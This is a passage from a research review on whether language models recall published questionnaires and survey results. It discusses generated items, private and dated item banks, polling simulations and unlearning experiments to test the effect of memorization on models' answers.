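Researchers can easily use a language model to replace 40 portraits with 4,000 new ones. But the model tends to write what is typical of its training text, which may include the questionnaire the researchers want to avoid. If asked for a statement about valuing power, it may closely paraphrase a PVQ-40 portrait. The sentence would be new, but another model trained on similar text could recognize it almost as easily as the original.

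Typical items are also likely to be obvious. Lee and colleagues had two psychology professionals, who were right 97.5% of the time, judge whether each of 200 TRAIT options indicated a high or low level of a trait. This shows that the options express the intended traits, but also that a model could easily identify which answer makes it look agreeable. Using new items like these helps rule out item recall but does little to rule out construct recognition. The constructs were much harder to recognize in the realistic scenarios in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*.

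Generated items can also differ from human-written ones in culture and intensity. Lee and colleagues warn that GPT-4 tends to reflect views more common in the "Global North". The original moral vignettes include a man having sex with a frozen chicken before cooking it, and an assistant trained to be inoffensive may avoid such scenes unless someone asks for them. This might partly explain why people judged the generated vignettes very slightly less morally wrong, although the difference could be due to chance.

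A model may also find its own items unusually easy to interpret. GPT-4 both wrote TRAIT and took it. It scored 86 out of 100 for agreeableness, almost the same as a Claude model's 87, so writing the test had no obvious effect on its score for that trait. To check this properly, researchers would have people and several companies' models write items for the same construct, then give all the items to all the models. If each model answered its own items differently from the rest, the researchers could measure the effect and remove it.

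Both teams took steps to make their items more varied. Yu and colleagues asked for vignettes on ten everyday themes, and limited each vignette to one short sentence so that new ones would look like the old. Lee and colleagues gave GPT-4 situations from a large database of everyday events, which other researchers had built with a language model. Neither step ensures that the new items differ much from published ones. Researchers could use a sentence encoder to find and discard generated items that closely resemble existing ones.

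### Keeping new items unseen

New items usually stop being useful once their study is published. Other researchers then reuse the items, translate them and print models' answers beside them. TRAIT, Contreras's questionnaire and the four dilemmas from 2023 are all public. Researchers can keep new items useful for longer in several ways, but each makes their work harder to check or compare.

Researchers can keep an item bank private. The Defining Issues Test works somewhat like this, since only buyers get the full text. Khandelwal and colleagues therefore could not print the original dilemmas and needed permission to share their translations, so readers can't judge whether a low score in Hindi reflects the model or a clumsy translation. Publishing a few sample items helps, as does publishing a hash, a short code computed from the file that later lets anyone verify that the researchers haven't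 changed the bank. Testing a commercial model still means sending the items to the company that runs it. A contract can forbid the company to train on them, but outsiders can't easily check that it complies.

Researchers can instead publish each set of items with a date and use it only for models with an earlier training cutoff. Anyone can then inspect the items, and the researchers write a new set for the next generation of models. Survey questions first asked after a model's cutoff offer the same protection, and researchers don't have to write new items themselves.

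Scores from dated sets are hard to compare across years. Researchers can link two sets by testing the same model on both. If it scores 4.2 for benevolence on the 2026 set and 3.9 on the 2027 set, the second set seems to give scores 0.3 points lower, so a newer model that scores 4.0 on the 2027 set would have scored about 4.3 on the 2026 set. This correction works only if the linking model had trained on neither set. If it had trained on the 2026 items, part of the 0.3 could be a familiarity effect, and every later model's corrected score would include that error. Researchers should therefore test linking models on both sets before publishing either, which means writing the items a year ahead. They also need several linking models, because any one of them may score unusually high or low on a particular set.

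Generating fresh items for every test removes the need to store them. The researchers publish the instructions for writing the items and withhold the items until the test is over. But nobody can check the items on people beforehand, and models that answer different items are harder to compare. If two models each choose between a high and a low option on their own 40 questions, and both would choose the high option half the time in the long run, their scores will often differ by 10 percentage points by chance and occasionally by more than 20. With 1,000 questions each, chance differences rarely exceed 4 or 5 points. Giving both models the same fresh set is even better, because an odd item then affects both. A developer could also use the published instructions to generate thousands of similar items for training.

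For values questionnaires, holding back the answers may matter more than holding back the items, because a model can't learn which number usually follows a portrait if the ratings are unpublished. Researchers who want an item set to last could publish the items and overall scores, and share item-by-item answers only on request. But that would slow down the kind of reanalysis that much of the evidence about contamination depends on.

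## National surveys and remembered public opinion

National surveys have many more published results than questionnaires such as the PVQ-40. The World Values Survey, Pew Research Center's polls and the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, publish the share of people who chose each answer, often by country, year, age and party. A model may therefore have learned that most people in a country hold some view even if the survey question was not in its training data.

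How much this matters depends on whether a researcher asks for the model's own view or for a prediction of how a group answers. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, did both with an early Anthropic model. They asked it 2,556 questions from Pew and the World Values Survey as written, then asked how someone from a particular country would respond.

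One question was whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. When asked for its own view, the model gave "depends on the situation" a probability of 67.3% and "morally unacceptable" 0.8%. When asked how a Russian would respond, it gave "morally unacceptable" 73.9% and "morally acceptable" 0.5%.

The first answer is the model's stated view, so it can't be wrong in the way an answer on a maths test can, but a memory of what most people think could still pull it towards theirs. The second answer is a prediction that can be checked against the published table, where about 31% of Russian respondents chose "unacceptable" and 42% "acceptable". A model that remembers the table will appear to understand Russians better than it does. This model evidently didn't remember the table or didn't use it. It justified its answer with generalities about traditional family values and Orthodox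 Christianity.

### Do known majorities pull a model's own view?

When the prompt named no country, the model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Memorization of published polls could produce this pattern, because so much English-language text reports American opinion. The pattern could also come from ordinary American writing or from the mostly North American raters whose feedback was used to train the model.

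The result on a single question can be just as ambiguous. When asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, the model gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, whereas 41.2% of Americans and 83.1% of Russians chose it in the survey. A model that reproduced the published American shares would have given the economy a probability near 41%. This model may have turned a modest American majority for democracy into near-certainty, or its developers may have trained it to favour democracy.

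Questions on which the public and a typical assistant disagree are more informative. Kirgis's results with moral vignettes suggest that remembered averages don't dominate a model's own judgements. To test this directly, researchers could pick a question that nobody has polled. They could train one copy of a model on invented reports that 70% of people agree and another on reports that 70% disagree, then ask both copies for their own view.

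### How well could a remembered table predict?

*The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) provides a useful benchmark for predicting survey answers. Ziaei described real respondents to the World Values Survey in about 60 words each, including their country, religion and general outlook, and had models predict their answers. The test covered 10,000 answers to six questions, from respondents in 12 countries.

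Always choosing the most common answer to each question would be right 52.6% of the time. Choosing the most common answer in the respondent's country would raise that to 63.2%, so someone who had memorised the country tables could reach this accuracy knowing only each respondent's country.

The 11 models that Ziaei hadn't trained on the survey scored between 38.4% and 52.8%. GPT-4o scored highest, almost the same as the rule that ignores countries. So there is no sign that these models made good use of a memorized table, although the data had been public since 2022. They may have memorized some of the figures but not used them, because the task was to answer as a particular person, not to name the national majority.

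### Questions newer than the training data

The main control is to ask about survey results published after a model's training cutoff. This has worked for ability tests. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) cites research that used the release dates of programming problems to reveal contamination in GPT models.

National surveys are harder to use as a test, because a model can be nearly right by repeating old figures. Suppose 60% of a country's respondents called religion very important in the last survey before the model's training cutoff, and 58% did in the first survey after it. A model that repeats the old figure will be off by only 2 points. If the new figure is 45%, the same model will be off by 15 points. A fair test therefore compares the model's error with the error from repeating the latest figure available before the cutoff.

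Old polls on related topics also help models predict opinions. According to Ziaei, Kim and Lee had earlier trained a model on the General Social Survey and used it to fill in individuals' opinions for years when pollsters hadn't asked a given question. The model scored 0.86 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but it did less well on questions pollsters had never asked.

The cutoff can also be uncertain. *Reading or Remembering?* notes that effective cutoffs often differ from reported ones. Two of the studies described below report different cutoff dates for GPT-4o mini, October 2023 and September 2024.

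### Verasight's zoning question

Verasight, a polling company, has tested simulated respondents against real ones several times. It sells surveys of people, so it has a commercial interest in showing that language models can't replace human respondents.

For the first test, *Your Polls On ChatGPT* (Morris, 2025) used a June 2025 poll of 1,500 American adults. Each prompt described one respondent's age, gender, race, education, income, location, ideology and party, and the model had to choose the answer that person would give. GPT-4o mini did best of the OpenAI models tested.

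One question was about limiting cities' power to restrict dense housing. Its wording described this policy as part of the "Abundance Agenda", a set of proposals Democrats were then debating. Morris chose the question because the debate was more recent than the model's training data.

| Question and answer | Real respondents | Simulated respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's performance: approve | 42% | 39% |
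| Trump's performance: disapprove | 55% | 60% |
| Trump's performance: don't know | 3% | 0% |
| Zoning: limit local rules | 28% | 59% |
| Zoning: keep local rules | 43% | 41% |
| Zoning: don't know | 29% | 0% |

The average error per answer option was about 4 points on Trump's performance, where approval and disapproval were each split into "strongly" and "somewhat". On zoning it was about 21 points ((31 + 2 + 29) / 3), and the simulation got the leading answer wrong. The missing "don't know" answers explain only part of the zoning error. Among real respondents with an opinion, 39% (28 / (28 + 43)) wanted to limit local rules, compared with 59% of the simulated ones.

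Both the zoning results and the June 2025 Trump approval figures were newer than the model's training data, whichever cutoff is right, so memory of those results can't explain why it did well on Trump and badly on zoning. For Trump, it could draw on years of polls from his first term, and the prompt stated each respondent's party, which predicts approval very well. Opinion on zoning doesn't divide as neatly by party, and nearly a third of people had no opinion about it.

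The comparison therefore shows how much old polls and party labels help, but not what happens when a model loses access to a remembered answer. One question would also be too few to show that.

### Questions submitted by researchers

Verasight's later test, reported in *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* (Morris and Leff, 2026), was much broader. Morris and Leff invited pollsters and market researchers to submit questions, and the company put them to 2,000 American adults in December 2025. GPT-5.2 then simulated the same people's answers. The real answers were too new for the model to have learned them in training.

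Across 52 questions with 305 answer options, the average error was 14.5 percentage points per option. It was lowest for politics, at 12.1 points, and highest for health care, at 23.4. Morris and Leff calculated these figures without the questions that allowed several answers, because the model did so badly on them. It never selected 24 of the 77 options in those questions.

An error of 14.5 points is easier to judge when compared with the error from a simple guess. One question in Verasight's published tables was about the importance of an undergraduate degree in the job market. All the simulated respondents chose "somewhat important", compared with 43% of the real ones. The model's average error across the five options was 23 points, while guessing 20% for each option would have produced an average error of about 10.

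On another question, about how often it was easy to get health care, every simulated respondent earning under $50,000 said "sometimes", compared with 4% of those earning over $150,000. Among real respondents, the shares were 17% and 10%. The model seems to have relied on a stereotype about income, without memorized results from a similar poll to correct it.

Some of its best results also depended little on memory. The average error was 3.8 points for interest in visiting a hypothetical "Trump Land" theme park. Pollsters had probably never asked about such a park, but the prompts now included each respondent's 2024 vote, which would have made the answers easy to guess. Neither an accurate prediction nor a poor one therefore proves whether a model's training data included related polls.

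Morris and Leff think political questions are easier because training data contains more about politics and because party predicts the answers. They can't separate these explanations because they did not compare new questions with previously published ones.

Newer models may do better. In *HouseholdBench* (2026), which tests predictions of households' economic behaviour and beliefs, Fable 5.1 came close to outperforming XGBoost, a standard machine-learning program, though language models still fell short.

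### Academic tests before and after the cutoff

*Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (Gong, Sanders and Schneier, 2026), one of the larger academic comparisons with American polls, has no such check. The researchers tested GPT-4o mini on 84 political questions from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, a survey of about 60,000 adults. The survey's organisers published the data in March 2023, before the model's training cutoff, which the researchers give as October 2023. The researchers think it unlikely that the training data included results for the specific groups they studied, but acknowledge that it may have included summaries of the survey.

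The model either answered each question 20 times as a member of a group, such as conservative white women, or directly estimated the percentage of the group choosing each option. The direct estimate was closer to the real distribution for 77.3% of the 1,680 combinations of question and group.

The main reason is probably that the simulated individuals often gave the same answer all 20 times. But a request for percentages also resembles a published poll table, so it might be better at eliciting remembered figures. The 2024 edition of the survey could help test this, because its organisers released it in April 2025, well after the model's cutoff. Gong and colleagues plan to use it in a future study.

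*A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) did compare survey years before and after a model's training cutoff, but the survey had no questions about values. It was an annual survey of people who monitor computer networks for attacks, covering 2017 to 2025 with no report for 2020. Seven models estimated the percentage of respondents who chose each answer in each year. The researchers included GPT-3.5 because its training data ended in 2021, so it could have seen the early results but not the later ones.

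The models' estimates matched the survey poorly throughout, and no model followed the changes from year to year. If GPT-3.5 had remembered the early reports, its estimates should have been better for those years, so this is evidence against recall of these reports. The result is only weak evidence about recall of the World Values Survey, whose results appear in far more places.

*Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models* (2025) shows that a model can do fairly well on a survey it can't have seen. The study used a GPT model to simulate respondents to a Bank of England survey from around the peak of British inflation in late 2022. The model's training data ended before prices surged.

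The overall distribution of answers matched the real one quite well, which rules out recall of the results as the explanation. But the match depended on adjusting the temperature, and the prompts supplied information about prices. Most values questions have no equivalent of the inflation rate to put in the prompt.

### Swapping the country names

When a survey is older than a model's training cutoff, researchers can change the information in the prompt and see which information the model's answers follow. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (Powdthavee and Geiger, 2026) did this with a survey of 129,902 people in 125 countries. Respondents said whether they would give 1% of their income to fight climate change and estimated how many others in their country would. Four models were asked to predict each country's average estimate.

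Given only a country's name, Claude 3.5 Haiku was off by 7.6 percentage points on average. When the prompt also stated how many people in the country were willing to give, the error fell to 5.4 points. Some of the accuracy in the first condition may have come from staying near the worldwide average of 43%, which requires no memory of individual countries.

The researchers then attached the wrong country names to the data. A model relying on remembered national results should answer for the named country and make much larger errors, but the average error changed by less than 1 point for every model. Reversing the figures for people's own willingness, so that high became low, raised the average error by 5.3 points for GPT-4o mini, 3.8 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1.6 for Llama 4 Maverick. Powdthavee and Geiger concluded that the models reasoned from the data supplied rather than retrieving memorised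 values.

That is convincing for GPT-4o mini and Gemini, but those were the two least accurate models. For Claude, the most accurate, reversing the figures raised the error by only 0.8 points, which was not statistically significant. Neither explanation accounts well for how little Claude's predictions depended on the name or the reversed figures.

The swap also tests memory only when the prompt supplies better information. A model might not use what it has memorized about Peru when the prompt contains eight facts about the country, but might use it when the prompt contains only the name. Repeating the test with a survey newer than the training cutoff would show whether the model is still accurate when given only country names.

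### A Lithuanian workplace survey

Researchers can also use a survey that was never prominent. For *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė used the answers of 263 Lithuanian employees to 68 items about their engagement at work, job performance and attitudes to change. These items don't measure values. Šarkauskaitė had collected the answers in 2020 for a master's thesis. Each of 37 models answered as 100 of the employees, based on facts such as age, education and job role.

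To test whether the models had memorised the Lithuanian items, the researchers asked them for an item by its number, or showed them one item and asked for the next. They counted an item as recalled if the model's wording was nearly identical to the published wording. The highest recall rate was 4.7%, and 22 models recalled nothing. Recall was unrelated to how closely a model's survey answers matched the employees' answers (a correlation of −0.04).

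The low rates are more informative than the correlation. A rate of 4.7% is about 3 successes in 64 attempts, and the next-highest models had about 2 in 64. With differences this small, even a real link between memory and accuracy would be hard to detect.

The researchers could not rule out that the models had also memorized the scales in English. One model, GLM-5.1, wrote in its reasoning that the job performance questionnaire has 18 items and began to list them in English.

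Their test covered the wording of the items, as the recall tests for inventories did, but a model could remember a question without remembering how people answered it. The models' accuracy is some evidence about whether they remembered the answers, and no model did so well that leaked results would be needed to explain it. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match to the full sample, the best model scored 0.81. A simple statistical model based only on the other 163 employees' answers scored 0.82, and the real answers of the 100 simulated employees scored 0.89.

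### Making a model forget the statistics

Researchers sometimes tell a model to answer as if it were an earlier date, but this does not reliably prevent recall. In *Representative Agents in Disguise*, Rillo (2025) gave models strict instructions of this kind and had them simulate respondents to the New York Fed's Survey of Consumer Expectations. Some models still produced references to later events, and models that reason before answering did so extensively.

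A more drastic method is *unlearning*, further training to remove something from a model's memory. Ami Dalloul and a co-author tried it in a 2026 working paper, *Can LLMs Mimic Household Surveys?*, to find out why models reproduce the average answer to the New York Fed's survey but almost none of the disagreement among respondents. The co-author describes the paper in *Can LLMs Replace Survey Respondents?* (Towards Data Science, 2026).

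In 2020, the median American in the survey expected inflation of about 3% over the next year, but individual answers ranged from about −25% to 27%. About 44% of respondents gave answers more than 3 percentage points away from the most common one. When the small open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct simulated the respondents, 92% of its answers were exactly the most common one, and none was more than 3 points away. Varied descriptions of the respondents and instructions not to look up statistics made no real difference.

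The researchers suspected that the model was recalling official figures, so they used two methods to train it to forget the monthly consumer price index and the published averages from the New York Fed's survey and a similar one by the University of Michigan. *Gradient ascent* reverses ordinary training by making the chosen text less probable. *Negative preference optimization* treats the text as a bad answer and limits how far the model can move away from it. With both methods, they also trained the model on individual survey answers to preserve its general abilities.

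| Version of the model | Answers identical to its most common one | Answers more than 3 points away |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 92% | 0% |
| After gradient ascent | 24% | 43% |
| After negative preference optimization | 37% | 43% |

Both methods brought the share of distant answers almost exactly to the human level. But the individual survey answers used in training are widely spread, so the model may have learned to spread out its answers from those examples, and forgetting the statistics may have contributed little. Training another copy on the individual answers without the forgetting step would separate the two effects.

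A second experiment checked whether the unlearned models behaved like people in other ways. In an earlier study, people had stated their inflation expectations, read information such as the Federal Reserve's 2% target, and then stated their expectations again. The researchers repeated this with 30,000 simulated people. The original model and the one trained with negative preference optimization revised their expectations almost identically whatever they read. The model trained with gradient ascent responded differently to different information, and for 80% of the simulated people, news about monetary policy lowered expectations by roughly as much as it had in the human study.

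So gradient ascent did more than add noise, but it didn't reproduce the population accurately, since the model gave college graduates the highest expectations, contrary to the human pattern. Results from the other method show that a model can give a realistic spread of answers on one test and still not react like real respondents.

Ziaei's results suggest that instruction tuning is another reason for narrow answers. Before instruction tuning, Llama 3.1 70B's simulated answers to the World Values Survey had 1.22 times the spread of the real ones, measured by standard deviation. After the first stage of tuning, the figure was 0.59. Both versions had the same exposure to survey results in pretraining, but only the tuned one gave overly uniform answers. Memory of the statistics may still contribute, especially for a number as widely reported as inflation. Researchers could find out how much by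 repeating the unlearning experiment on a model without instruction tuning.
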